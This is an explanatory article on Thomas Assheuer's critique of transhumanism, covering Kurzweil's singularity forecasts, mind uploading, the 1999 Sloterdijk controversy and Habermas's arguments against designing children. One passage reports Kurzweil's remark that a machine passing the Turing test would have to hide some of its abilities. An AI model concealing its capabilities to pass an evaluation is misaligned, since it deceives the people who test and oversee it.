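# Thomas Assheuer's critique of transhumanism as a secular doctrine of salvation

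## Thomas Assheuer and the transhumanist hopes he criticises

Thomas Assheuer (born 1955) is a German journalist who writes about philosophy and politics for the Hamburg weekly *Die Zeit*. There he has criticised transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to exceed the present limits of the human body, mind and lifespan. The American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, one of its most prominent advocates, expects human beings to merge with artificial intelligence by 2045. Assheuer reads such hopes as a secular doctrine of salvation (in German, *Heilslehre*), meaning one that sets out, without appealing to God, what people must be saved from, by what means, and into what state.

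### A critic in the feuilleton

KrimDok, a criminology database at the University of Tübingen, lists Assheuer as an editor in the feuilleton of *Die Zeit* who studied literature and philosophy and writes mainly about philosophy, current politics and cinema. He is included because of his early writing on the German far right, above all *Rechtsradikale in Deutschland*, a book about the old and the new right. His *Tragik der Freiheit* (2014) is about Botho Strauß, a playwright and novelist whose right-wing conservative essays caused a lasting quarrel in Germany. Assheuer follows Strauß's thinking through forty years of work and finds in the early plays and stories a diagnosis of the times that has become topical again. Neither book is about technology. He approaches Kurzweil as a reader of ideas and ideologies, with no background in computing or biology.

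The feuilleton is the culture and debate section of a German newspaper, which carries reviews as well as long essays on politics, science and religion. German intellectuals have fought many of their public disputes there. In Politik & Kultur's *Machterwerb und Machtmissbrauch*, a columnist and self-described feuilleton addict complains that the section is losing space, quality, breadth and importance, and looks back to the years of Frank Schirrmacher, the co-publisher of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* who died in 2014.

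An essay in these pages offers an interpretation. The writer takes a book, a speech or a public mood and works out which ideas it contains and where they come from, and readers judge whether the reading fits. Such essays report no experiments and seldom have footnotes, and an editor decides what to print without a panel of specialists. An essay of this kind can show that Kurzweil tells history as a road to redemption, because anyone can check his books. It cannot show that no scanner will ever record a whole brain, or that medicine will fail to slow ageing. Equally, a working brain scanner would not refute the interpretation.

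### Enhancement

Katholische Akademie in Bayern (2023), a Catholic academy in Munich, sums up the transhumanist aim as making people more intelligent, creative, capable, robust and healthy than their natural development has so far allowed. Humanity would fuse with its machines and steer its own evolution towards goals it chose itself. Kurzweil calls this the continuation of evolution by other means. Some scholars define the term more narrowly. Krüger (2019), in *Virtualität und Unsterblichkeit*, reserves "transhumanism" for projects in which human beings themselves continue to develop, through diet, prosthetics or the freezing of the dead, and uses "posthumanism" for visions in which robots or artificial intelligence carry progress forward. By that distinction Kurzweil is a posthumanist, but most writers call him a transhumanist, and the wider usage is more convenient here.

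Enhancement means technical or genetic change that raises human abilities above the normal level, rather than treating illness. The same technique can be used for either purpose. A drug that brings a dementia patient's memory back into the normal range is treatment, but it is enhancement if it lets a healthy student memorise twice as much. Likewise, a brain implant is treatment if it lets a paralysed woman move a cursor, and enhancement if it gives a healthy engineer extra working memory.

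Some treatments are hard to classify as either therapy or enhancement. A vaccine prevents disease, but it does so by giving a healthy body a resistance it did not have before. Remedies for ageing are even harder to classify. A weak heart is normal at ninety, so a remedy for ageing counts as enhancement if the standard is the average ninety-year-old, but as medicine if ageing is a disease. Transhumanists can leave the question open because they want both, but the distinction matters most to people who would permit medicine and restrict enhancement.

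Kurzweil defends enhancement as nothing new. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he answers the question of whether people should merge their brains with AI by saying that AI did not come from Mars. People made it, and he sees it as a way of enlarging who they are: "We expand how we think. That's the definition of humans." The article lists him as an adviser to the brain-interface company Subsense. Others propose the same merger out of worry. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the entrepreneur Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman have both described merging with computers as the only hope of keeping superintelligent machines under control.

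### Mind uploading

Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a person's mind to a computer by copying the structure and activity of the brain. Researchers usually call the technical side whole brain emulation. In *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, Sandberg (2013) describes the basic idea as scanning a particular brain in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on suitable hardware. If the model is faithful enough, it will behave in essentially the same way as the original brain.

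The scan would have to capture the nerve cells, their branches and their synapses (the contact points through which one cell acts on another) in enough detail to tell strong synapses from weak ones. Many proposals assume that a preserved brain is cut into very thin slices, which destroys the original. Software would then turn the images into a wiring diagram and give each cell a rule for responding to signals. To run the model, a computer would apply these rules repeatedly in tiny time steps, while a robotic or simulated body would supply sights and sounds and carry out movements.

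Much of the appeal of emulation is that nobody has to understand how a brain produces thought, just as a clerk can copy a page in a language he cannot read. Sandberg himself says that emulation would copy biological intelligence without necessarily understanding it.

The standard technical account of whole brain emulation is a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). Sandberg and Bostrom wrote it after a two-day workshop in May 2007 with experts in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. They describe emulation as potentially a radical form of human enhancement, and they raise the prospect of backup copies and "digital immortality", provided that the ethical problems and the problem of identity are resolved first. The workshop participants did not try to resolve these problems; according to the roadmap, they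 discussed feasibility and milestones and avoided philosophical questions.

Those questions concern the assumption that a person is a pattern of information, on which the whole hope depends. A melody stays the same whether a piano or a flute plays it. If a person is like that, the pattern of connections and signals that makes her who she is could continue in silicon. The assumption contains two claims, and someone might accept one without the other. The first is that the running model would have a mind, with thoughts and feelings, rather than merely behave as if it had one. The second is that this mind would be hers, rather than that of a new person with her memories. The difference is clear if the scan leaves her brain unharmed, because two people would then wake up with the same past.

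Kurzweil accepts the informational premise. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he recalls that he had already described "the basis of consciousness as information" in 2005. But in the book's opening pages he describes a gradual move to computers, with the person awake throughout, rather than a single moment of transfer. He expects people in the 2030s to connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. The non-biological part of each mind would soon have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and would keep growing.

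### Longevity escape velocity

The hope for immortality is usually more modest than the word suggests. Metzinger (2017), in *Silicon Valley is selling an ancient dream of immortality*, quotes Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) on a future in which humans and their computers can "change the nature of mortality". Kurzweil now relies on longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds at least one year of life expectancy for every year that passes.

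If someone has 20 years left to live and medicine adds 1.2 years each calendar year, then after ten years she has used up 10 and gained 12, so she has 22 left. A person who starts with L years and gains g years per calendar year has L + (g − 1) × t left after t years. The years left decrease when g is below 1, stay the same when it equals 1, and increase when it is above 1. Hopewell (2026), in *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'*, puts today's gain at only a few months a year. With a gain of three months a year, or g = 0.25, the same person has 12.5 years left after ten years and dies after about 27.

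The formula also explains why the date matters so much to people who hold this hope. If the gain stays at three months a year until the end of 2032 and then passes one year, someone with six years left at the end of 2026 would lose four and a half of them by that date and still have a year and a half left, but someone with four years left would die in 2032, a few months too early. Kurzweil is 78 and, Hopewell notes, has said openly that he intends to live long enough to benefit.

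In his 2024 book he wrote that "the most diligent and informed people" would reach escape velocity by around 2030, and that by the end of the 2030s people would largely be able to overcome disease and ageing. In interviews in 2026 he moved the date for escape velocity to 2032. He argues that AI would speed up progress by designing drugs and testing them on simulated biology within hours, whereas clinical trials take years. Others who share the hope set later dates. Aubrey de Grey, a longevity campaigner, gives about even odds for the mid to late 2030s, and the geneticist George Church has suggested 2050.

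Gefen (2026) points out in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* that people would still die from accidents, violence, disasters and infections. According to Gefen, Kurzweil says that death from ageing may no longer be inevitable, not that everyone will feel 25 forever. Supporters of uploading say it could prevent some of the remaining deaths, since a person with a backup copy could survive a car crash.

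### The singularity

In its most general sense, the singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that human life changes in ways no one can forecast. Kahn traces the term's popularity to a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author. Vinge's idea was that engineers build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. That machine designs a better one, which does the same. If the first round of design took two years and each later round took half as long as the one before, even an endless series of rounds would fit into four years.

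In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains. Vinge's singularity, which did not require a literal infinity, was "the point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules."

Kurzweil took over the word "singularity" in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and changed its meaning. For him the decisive event is a merger in which people extend their brains with artificial neurons in the cloud and multiply their intelligence. He insists that the word is a metaphor, because a quantity that grows exponentially doubles at regular intervals but never becomes infinite. He uses it to convey that people cannot comprehend so radical a change at their present level of intelligence, though he writes that they will enhance themselves quickly enough to keep up as the change happens.

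He bases his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every sixteen months, and that by the time he finished the 2024 book a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much as in 2005. These figures are consistent, since an 11,200-fold increase takes between thirteen and fourteen doublings, or about eighteen years.

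The first of the two famous dates is 2029. In 1999, Kurzweil predicted that by then a machine would pass the Turing test, meaning that its side of a written conversation would be indistinguishable from a person's. He repeated the forecast in 2005 and 2024, and he has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules he describes as much harder than usual. He says a machine able to pass would have to hide some of its abilities, because instant answers to every mathematical problem would give it away.

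The second date, 2045, comes from the 2005 book. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by a research project on the future of AI, reconstructs the calculation:

- Kurzweil puts the processing power of all living human brains together at about 10²⁶ computations per second.
- In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second, and the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, a billion times as much. One year's new hardware will then roughly match all human brains.
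- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy 10²⁶ computations per second. One year's new hardware will have a billion times the power of all human brains.

Kurzweil places the singularity at the point where intelligence has expanded a billionfold, because he judges that the expansion in the early 2030s will not yet be profound enough. The date therefore depends on a threshold he chose himself. He grants that hardware is not sufficient and expects the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. In 2005 he argued that the resolution of brain scans and the size of the databases built from them were both doubling about once a year.

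*Machines of Loving Grace*, from September 2025, gives both dates as his standing forecasts, and itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that he still holds to them. He has been less consistent about the size of the promised gain, which is a billionfold in one of the statements that *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes and "many millions-fold" in the 2024 book.

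Several technology executives have announced that the singularity is already here. Musk did so in January 2026, Altman in July, and in August Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors that the world had entered it on 1 January. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. Clark cited Vinge and meant AI that makes science advance too fast for people to follow. Someone could agree with Clark about 2026 and still expect the merger that Kurzweil predicts for 2045.

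Kurzweil fits that merger into a history of the universe in six epochs, each of which builds on the information processing of the last. Physics and chemistry come first, then life with its DNA, then brains, then human beings and their technology, which is the current epoch. The fifth will begin when a machine passes the Turing test, and in it people will join their minds to their computers. In the sixth, intelligence will spread through the universe and turn ordinary matter into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as densely as physics permits. Kurzweil writes that people will have changed life on earth profoundly for the better by 2045 if they meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges on the way, but that if they fail, "our very survival is in question."

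## What Assheuer argues in Die Zeit

Assheuer has been writing against hopes of this kind since at least 1999, though the texts that best show his position are about people other than Kurzweil. No *Die Zeit* essay in which he criticizes Kurzweil by name has come to light so far, but one may well exist. In "Das Zarathustra-Projekt" ("The Zarathustra Project"), published in *Die Zeit* on 2 September 1999, he attacked the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk for a lecture on breeding and genetic engineering. Assheuer (2025) turned to Silicon Valley in *Faschismus als Endsieg der Evolution?* ("Fascism as the Final Victory of Evolution?"), published in the monthly *Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik*. There he criticizes Elon Musk, the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, and Curtis Yarvin, a self-taught philosopher who wants to bring back monarchy.

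In both texts, Assheuer describes what his opponents want to be rid of, by what means, and what they expect to get in return, and he names what he thinks would be lost. He does not lay out a doctrine of salvation point by point in either text, and in the later one his own words are creed, cult and myth.

### A lecture on taming and breeding

Sloterdijk, born in 1947, became a public figure with the sensational success of his *Kritik der zynischen Vernunft* in 1983. In July 1999 he spoke at a conference on philosophy after Martin Heidegger at Schloss Elmau in Upper Bavaria. The philosopher Christian Thies points out in *Die Sloterdijk-Debatte* (1999), a talk he gave in Rostock that December, that Sloterdijk had read the same text in Basel some years before and that many of its ideas were already in his books. The text caused a scandal only when he read it at Elmau.

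The lecture, "Regeln für den Menschenpark" ("Rules for the Human Park"), is about how people tame one another. Sloterdijk describes humanism as a correspondence in which books are long letters to friends the author has never met, and reading them makes people gentler. He thinks this has stopped working, because large modern societies no longer hold together the way a literary society does, and the entertainment media bring out the brutality that reading was supposed to restrain. In his 1946 letter on humanism, Heidegger had asked people to become guardians of Being. Sloterdijk finds that too pious and asks instead how human beings became tame in the first place. From Nietzsche's *Zarathustra* he takes the suspicion that people have bred themselves to be small and harmless, and that education has therefore been accompanied by a hidden history of selection. Genetic engineering makes that selection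 an explicit issue. He closes with Plato's *Statesman*, in which the ruler is a herdsman of people who sets aside the unsuitable ones and weaves bold and moderate natures together.

Sloterdijk makes his point with puns, including "Lektionen und Selektionen" (lessons and selections). German readers also know "Selektion" as the word for the sorting of prisoners on the ramp at Auschwitz, and some of the outrage was about his playful use of it.

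### The charge of 1999

Before he discusses the lecture, Assheuer describes trust in science as worship. He writes that philosophers had given up interpreting the world as a whole and that natural scientists had cheerfully taken over the job. In his account, the public knelt before astrophysical liturgies and took its blessing from research on apes.

Assheuer reads Sloterdijk as wanting to reconcile philosophy and natural science. True philosophers and genetic engineers would form a group, free from democracy and finished with moral questions, that would revise the human species through selection and breeding. In Assheuer's reconstruction of the argument, humanism tried and failed to free people from their savagery, and it also made them petty and harmless. Nobody can be both harmless and barbaric, so genetic selection must replace the lessons of the Enlightenment. Selection is too important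 to leave to chance, or to geneticists who might get it wrong. Sloterdijk therefore calls for a "code of anthropotechnics" (his word for techniques that shape human beings), and an intellectual elite would plan people's traits.

The program Assheuer attributes to Sloterdijk is close to a story of redemption. In it, people need saving from the brutality and smallness that humanism has left them with, and genetic engineering is the means. Philosophers lead the way because they remember most vividly what is best. Assheuer finds the final state in the Heideggerian vocabulary, in which modernity has estranged human beings from their original "Being" and breeding would take them back to it. He complains that Sloterdijk doesn't explain what the new human being would be like.

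Assheuer's objection is moral and political. He argues that genetic engineering has destroyed the last belief in a timeless human core, and that this threatens people's relations as free equals. He cites the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who explains the old dread of genetic engineering as a fear of losing responsibility, and with it the knowledge of good and evil. In Assheuer's account, Sloterdijk responds to that dread by offering the laboratories a truce. He gives their work philosophical approval, which places it beyond criticism, and in exchange claims a royal kind of knowledge for philosophy. The result would be a pacified class society in which people bring their own bodies to market as capital. Assheuer thinks such fantasies have replaced the utopia of justice, and that when reality seems impossible to change, people are told to adapt to it, even genetically.

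He also traces the idea to earlier scientists. In 1962 Julian Huxley, the biologist who had popularised the word "transhumanism" a few years earlier, proposed to improve the quality of the world's population through eugenic selection. At a Ciba Foundation symposium, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg looked forward to regulating the size of the human brain before birth. Assheuer credits Francis Crick with a daydream about a space traveller with grasping feet and an ape-like pelvis, but the words are those of J. B. S. Haldane, another biologist at the symposium. The error doesn't affect his point that respectable scientists had been talking this way for decades and by 1999 were close to having the tools. Dolly the sheep, cloned from a body cell, had been in the news since February 1997.

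### Sloterdijk's reply and the text of the lecture

Sloterdijk had already defended himself in the *Frankfurter Rundschau*, saying that he had only paraphrased Heidegger. Assheuer replied in his article that this was true of the unimportant part but false of the whole. On 9 September, *Die Zeit* printed two open letters from Sloterdijk under the headline "Die Kritische Theorie ist tot" ("Critical theory is dead"). One was to Assheuer and the other to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom he accused of directing the controversy from behind the scenes. According to Thies, these letters turned the dispute into a major public controversy. Television programmes covered it, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* ran an article on it every day, and the excitement subsided only in October.

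The wording of the lecture supports Assheuer less than his summary suggests. Assheuer presents prenatal selection as the first measure under consideration, but in the lecture it comes last in a series of questions: whether the long-term development will lead to a genetic reform of the species, whether a future technology will get as far as planning traits, and whether humanity can move from accepting births as fate to choosing them. Sloterdijk himself calls these questions and describes the prospect as blurred and uncanny. He never proposes a committee of philosophers and geneticists. The lines about sages with a lively memory of the best belong to his retelling of Plato, and he ends by remarking that the sages, like the gods, seem to have withdrawn and left people alone with their half-knowledge, which fits poorly with the idea that he wants to put sages in charge.

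But he does recommend the code. He says that refusing to use the new powers will prove sterile, so people will have to use them actively and write rules for doing so. He does not say whether his code would forbid or permit particular uses. A listener in 1999 had some reason to be uneasy about a speaker who used the vocabulary of breeding for an hour without saying what the rules would be.

Assheuer's best evidence comes from a collection that Sloterdijk edited at the start of the 1990s, rather than from the lecture. In it, Sloterdijk recommended dropping the old European view of the world in favour of a "biologism" that aimed at an intelligent humanity. Assheuer's own quotation shows that Sloterdijk ruled out clever mutants ruling as a class over ordinary people. But Sloterdijk went on to say that even the worst outcome would be no worse than what happens when intelligent and nobler people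 do no selecting. That sentence favours selection by an elite and makes Assheuer's suspicion understandable, but it doesn't show that the questions Sloterdijk raised in 1999 were a programme.

Thies helps describe what went wrong by distinguishing three ways of reading the lecture: as a symptom of something its author is hiding, as literature, or as a set of claims to check. He places the newspaper critics among those who read for symptoms. Such readers want to expose what the author is hiding, and they can easily take the word "whether" as part of the concealment. Thies defends Sloterdijk against the suspicion of fascism, which he says poisons public debate, and he counts the article in *Die Zeit* among those that imputed fascist ideas to the lecture. Assheuer never uses the word "fascist", but his tone implies it when he writes of eugenic delusion and of ideas on the border of the totalitarian.

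Sloterdijk's lecture also fared badly under the stricter reading. Thies reports that the philosopher Ernst Tugendhat searched it for anything about the ethics of genetic engineering and found nothing, and that the sociologist Ulrich Beck compared it to a bicycle bell on an intercontinental aircraft. If they are right, the lecture was too vague to contain the plan for remaking humanity that Assheuer found in it.

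### Silicon Valley and eternal life

By 2025 the people Assheuer was writing about had money and political allies. He starts by asking why Germany's nationalist right, which is attached to soil and origins, gets on so well with American investors who want rockets, brain chips and artificial intelligence. Both hate what they call the old system, and both welcome Donald Trump as the start of an exodus from servitude. Those shared views alone would make for a short-lived alliance of convenience, but Assheuer suspects an older connection in the writer Ernst Jünger (1895–1998), whom he calls, admitting to some exaggeration, the missing link between the European right and the "cyberlibertarians".

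Jünger's *Der Arbeiter* ("The Worker") of 1932 is a vision of total technical mobilisation, in which a hardened new human type replaces the bourgeois individual. Assheuer draws one chain of thought out of it:

- Technology and nature are not opposites, because a single hidden force produces both.
- The line between what has grown and what someone has made is therefore an illusion, and so is the line between human being and machine.
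- If a single force drives everything, history has a direction, and it leads to the organic coupling of people and technology in a "transhuman whole".

Jünger's example was a Japanese torpedo with a soldier inside who steered it to the target and died in the explosion. Assheuer grants that Musk's fantasies of merger are pleasantly bloodless by comparison, but argues that Musk too sees the coupling of human and machine as where evolution is heading. Musk's company Neuralink experiments with connecting brains to computers. The distant goal, in Assheuer's words, is a "divine superintelligence" that will deliver the eternal life religion could only promise on earth.

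This is the closest Assheuer comes to the hopes that Kurzweil made famous. He gives it one sentence and cites nothing from Musk to support it. Musk's best-known reason for merging humans with machines is the fear of losing control of the machines, which has little to do with living forever. The sentence would suit Kurzweil better, since he does connect the merger with overcoming death.

The religious reading is stronger for Andreessen and Thiel. Andreessen wrote his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) as a creed, with many lines opening "We believe". Assheuer quotes the passage that bases belief in competition on belief in evolution, and belief in evolution on belief in life, and calls it techno-evangelical. Thiel uses the Bible explicitly. According to Assheuer, he treats environmentalists as a manifestation of the Antichrist, evil disguised as goodness, and fears that the promise of "peace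 and security" will let the Antichrist set up a totalitarian world state. Assheuer connects that phrase to Jünger, who also despised people who ask for peace and security. The simpler source is Paul's First Letter to the Thessalonians, where people say these words just before destruction overtakes them.

The beliefs Assheuer describes together make up most of a doctrine of salvation. The evils are stagnation and, beyond it, death. Andreessen and Thiel blame stagnation on regulators, universities and anyone who talks of risk or limits to growth. Rescue comes from technology that nobody slows down, and the people who bring it are "promethean geniuses" or, in Thiel's circle, benevolent autocrats who push through an order friendly to innovation.

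The promised state is harder to define. On Assheuer's account, it is eternal life for Musk, while for Jünger it is a community whose members use their machines as naively as an animal uses its organs. Jünger thought that technical change fills people with dread and that myths must calm them. Assheuer calls this programme a "remythologising" of the world. He sees the same programme in Botho Strauß, the subject of his 2014 book, who understands technical innovations as the outward expression of an invisible spirit.

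### What he holds against it

Assheuer objects to transhumanism because it frees people from having to justify the technology they build, not because resembling a religion is itself a fault. If every invention is a gift of evolution, he argues, people have only to accept it gratefully. Jünger wanted people to consent to technical progress without conditions or control by society, and politicians and investors find the same message convenient today. The word "cult" describes the condition in which such consent has become automatic. Freedom and obedience are then identical, because people instinctively want what they have to want. Assheuer contrasts this with democracy, the rule of law, public debate and the critical individual.

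Assheuer accuses the cyberlibertarians of "halving" modernity, because they worship its technical possibilities and hold its democratic and cultural side in contempt. He does not oppose technology itself. He has good evidence of the contempt. Yarvin says he does not believe in voting at all, and Andreessen has said that universities which sabotage America's future deserve "the bureaucratic death penalty". The evidence for the historical link is weaker. Musk has recommended *In Stahlgewittern*, Jünger's diary of the First World War, and Andreessen names the Italian futurist Marinetti as a forerunner, but Assheuer gives no evidence that either has read *Der Arbeiter*. He shows a similarity between two ways of thinking and warns against overstating it, but then writes that Musk today thinks "exactly" as Jünger did.

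The objection also does not apply to everyone whom the religious comparison fits. Someone can long for eternal life, even for a divine superintelligence, and still accept that parliaments and courts should decide what companies may build. The objection does apply in full to an investor who has no interest in immortality but insists that progress is inevitable and that regulators should get out of the way. Kurzweil falls somewhere between the two. His talk of continuing evolution by other means is the idea that Assheuer attacks in Jünger, but the conditions he attaches to a good outcome leave room for the kind of public judgement that Assheuer wants to protect.

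In both texts Assheuer objects to people who present a technical programme as the course of nature or of Being and who would let an elite carry it out. In 1999 the technology was embryo selection, and he most feared the loss of human equality, which genetic selection would undermine at birth. By 2025 he is writing about connecting brains with computers, and he most fears the loss of democratic control over technology.

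The technologists of 2025 also differ from Sloterdijk in how they treat religion. They take over a religious promise and say that machines will fulfil it. Sloterdijk, as Assheuer described him in 1999, disliked such promises and blamed monotheism for infecting people with fatal hopes of salvation. Assheuer sided with the religious tradition in that article, writing that injustice stops being a scandal once people forget the old image of human beings as equals made in the likeness of God.

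## The tradition behind the critique

Two years after Assheuer defended the old image of human beings as equals made in the likeness of God, Jürgen Habermas used it to argue against genetic design. Habermas was the leading heir of critical theory, and *Celebrated philosopher Jürgen Habermas dies aged 96* (Dege and Braun, 2026) ranks him among the most influential thinkers of the twentieth century. Max Horkheimer and Theodor W. Adorno founded critical theory, a tradition of social philosophy, in Frankfurt in the 1930s. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947), they argued that reason had freed people from myth and given them power over nature, but had also given some people power over the rest and was turning back into myth.

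Habermas thought they had gone too far. In *Laudatio*, a speech given when Habermas received the German Book Trade's Peace Prize, Reemtsma (2001) sums up Habermas's objection that if all reason is ideology, the critic has no standard left to criticise by. Habermas found a standard in ordinary argument, because people who try to convince one another already treat each other as free to say no.

Assheuer's complaint that investors "halve" modernity, by keeping its technology and despising its public debate, is close to this way of thinking. Habermas attacked a "positivistically halved rationalism" in 1964, and Ulrich Beck later wrote of a halved modernity. But such phrases are common among German intellectuals, so the similar wording is weak evidence that either writer influenced Assheuer.

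### Assheuer, Habermas and the dispute of 1999

The firmest evidence connecting Assheuer to critical theory is two interviews he conducted with Jürgen Habermas. Joris, in *Habermas on the Economic Crisis*, reproduces part of the first, which was about the financial crisis and was done for *Die Zeit* in November 2008. e-flux's *Jürgen Habermas on Brexit* has part of the second, from after the British vote to leave the European Union. Neither topic has much to do with transhumanism, and Assheuer also interviewed thinkers outside critical theory. In Derrida and Assheuer (2000), *Intellectual Courage*, he questions the French philosopher Jacques Derrida about politics and the role of intellectuals.

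Sloterdijk claimed a much closer connection, in which Assheuer acted as Habermas's proxy. Jahsonic's blog post *Critical Theory is dead* quotes an English summary of Sloterdijk's open letters of September 1999. Sloterdijk had heard that Habermas was talking about him to many people but not to him, and he accused Habermas of sending photocopies of the lecture everywhere to mobilise an attack. Borrowing from Habermas's phrase "the forceless force of the better argument", he accused critical theory of relying on the "forceless force of the quicker denunciation". Critical theory, he wrote, had been an answer for the children of the Nazi era and had outlived its use.

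Habermas answered in *Die Zeit* on 16 September. In the lines Thies quotes, he accuses Sloterdijk of thoughtlessly repeating the conservative sociologist Arnold Gehlen's old complaint that West German intellectuals were too moralistic. Habermas added that even Gehlen, in his resentful last years, would have hesitated to join in the fanfare of the "trembling rotten bones", an allusion to a Nazi song. Thies finds this intolerable. He also reports that Habermas seems to have called Sloterdijk a "genuine fascist" in private.

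These lines attack Sloterdijk's thinking but do not address the charge of behind-the-scenes influence. *Flirting with fascism*, an account in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, reports that copies of the lecture circulated among academics soon after the conference. That fits Sloterdijk's story but does not identify the sender. Even if Habermas gave Assheuer a copy, that would not show that he dictated the article. Thies adds another motive for the quarrel, a struggle for influence over the academic list of the publisher Suhrkamp.

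Habermas developed his case against genetic design in *The Future of Human Nature*, which appeared in 2001, too late to be a source for Assheuer's article. Habermas had written three cautious articles on human cloning by the end of 1999, but Assheuer cites Ronald Dworkin instead on the dread of genetic engineering.

### Habermas on designed children

In *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas (2003) first has to explain why a philosopher should interfere at all. Like the American liberal John Rawls, he thinks a just society leaves people to decide for themselves how to live. He makes an exception for technology that could change people's understanding of themselves as free and responsible, which every moral argument presupposes. He calls the study of this shared self-understanding "species ethics", and he does not want to leave it to "biologists and engineers intoxicated by science fiction."

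His target is "liberal eugenics", in which parents, not the state, choose children's genes according to their own preferences. He begins with consent. A doctor who corrects a gene for a severe hereditary disease can treat the embryo as the person it will become and presume that this person would agree. Parents who choose genes for musical talent can't presume that, because they don't know what their child will want to do with her life. In *The Future of Human Nature*, a review of the book, Levy reports that Habermas would allow only interventions that prevent very serious congenital defects.

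Habermas admits that the boundary between therapy and enhancement is blurred, and he finds it paradoxical that the law must draw its clearest lines there. One of his examples is preimplantation diagnosis, in which doctors test embryos at the eight-cell stage. If parents have several embryos to choose from, rather than one to accept or reject, they can start looking for the best one.

Habermas's next argument is about authorship of one's life, and it draws on the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard. For Kierkegaard, a person becomes herself by looking back over her life, taking responsibility for it and deciding how to go on. Habermas thinks she can do this only if nobody else planned her starting point. Until now, the chance combination of two sets of chromosomes has guaranteed that. A designed person would find somebody else's intention at her starting point. In a passage that *Medicine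 as Culture Illness* (2025) quotes, Habermas writes that she "may feel the lack of a mental precondition" for taking sole responsibility for her life.

Finally, the designer and the designed person are no longer equals. The parents have made an irreversible decision about their daughter's body, and she can never make a similar one about theirs. Habermas says people should have this kind of control only over things. He expects designed children to hold their designers liable for the results, much as some parents of disabled children already sue doctors for mistaken prenatal diagnoses, as though the disability were damage to property. Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?* connects equality to authorship, explaining that in Habermas's moral theory each person has to see herself as the author of her own life and treat others on the same basis.

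### The comparison with upbringing

No child chooses her upbringing either. Parents decide which language she speaks and which school she attends, and some start her on the violin at four. If that is permissible, it is not obvious why giving her a gene for a good musical ear should be different.

Habermas answers that an adolescent can examine her upbringing, reject part of it and work out a different understanding of herself, and in this way make up for her parents' one-sided responsibility for her. She can't do the same with a genome they chose, and all that remains for her, he writes, is "fatalism and resentment."

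This answer depends on two features of genetic design as Habermas describes it: another person intended the result, and the daughter cannot undo it. An ordinary genome cannot be revised either, but nobody intended it. Parents intend an upbringing, but a grown daughter can argue with it.

The contrast between upbringing and genetic design is less sharp than Habermas needs. Severe neglect in the first years can leave damage that no later reflection removes, while a daughter with a gene for a good musical ear can still refuse to practise. And if adults could one day edit their own genes safely, their parents' choice would no longer be final. The argument then depends on how it feels to know that somebody designed you, which nobody could know when Habermas wrote. Reemtsma calls this part of the theory a hypothesis with a question mark, though Habermas does not want society to test it by experiment.

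Not all critical theorists were persuaded by Habermas. In *Contra Habermas and towards a critical theory of human nature*, Moss (2006) accuses him of retreating into an "ethics of abstention" and abandoning his earlier interest in anthropology, the question of what kind of creature a human being is. Moss considers Habermas's rejection of liberal eugenics worse than the problem it was meant to solve.

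### The adult who chooses for herself

Habermas did not take transhumanists very seriously. *Was vom Transhumanismus übrigbleibt* (Singer 2020) quotes his 2001 description of them as a handful of freaked-out intellectuals whose fantasies of breeding people were, for the time being, only good for a media spectacle. He was equally dismissive of "adolescent speculations" about superintelligent robots. His argument does apply to transhumanists who want parents to be free to enhance their children, but much less to uploading.

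Suppose a woman of seventy asks a company to scan her brain and run the copy. She can consent herself, so nobody has to presume her consent, and she can answer for the decision. Habermas briefly considers an adult who corrects her own genome. He says that this too touches humanity's ethical self-understanding, but he does not show that the adult wrongs anyone. A critic who objects to the older woman's choice therefore needs a different argument.

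Uploading could still raise Habermas's problem. If the copy is a new person with the woman's memories, then she and the company have made somebody. If they also removed the copy's fear of death or doubled her concentration before starting her up, they would be designing another person's mind without being able to ask her. The copy would remember agreeing to the changes, but on this view the person who agreed was someone else.

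### Creator and creature

Habermas restated the argument in religious terms in "Faith and Knowledge", his acceptance speech for the Peace Prize on 14 October 2001. He starts from the verse in Genesis in which God creates human beings in his own image, which he says one can understand without believing it. Love requires someone who can recognise and return it, so a loving God has to create beings who are free. But they remain creatures and are not God's equals in origin. Habermas thinks this "creatureliness" expresses an intuition that can also mean something to people with no feeling for religion.

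Habermas argues that as long as the difference between creator and creature is absolute, being made by God does not take away anyone's freedom. God's shaping enables and obliges people to be free, unlike the work of an engineer applying laws of nature or a computer scientist following the rules of a code. But if another human being takes God's place and interferes with the chance mixing of chromosomes to suit his own preferences, one equal has fixed the nature of another. Habermas ends by asking whether the first person to do this would not destroy the equal freedom that people need to be different from one another.

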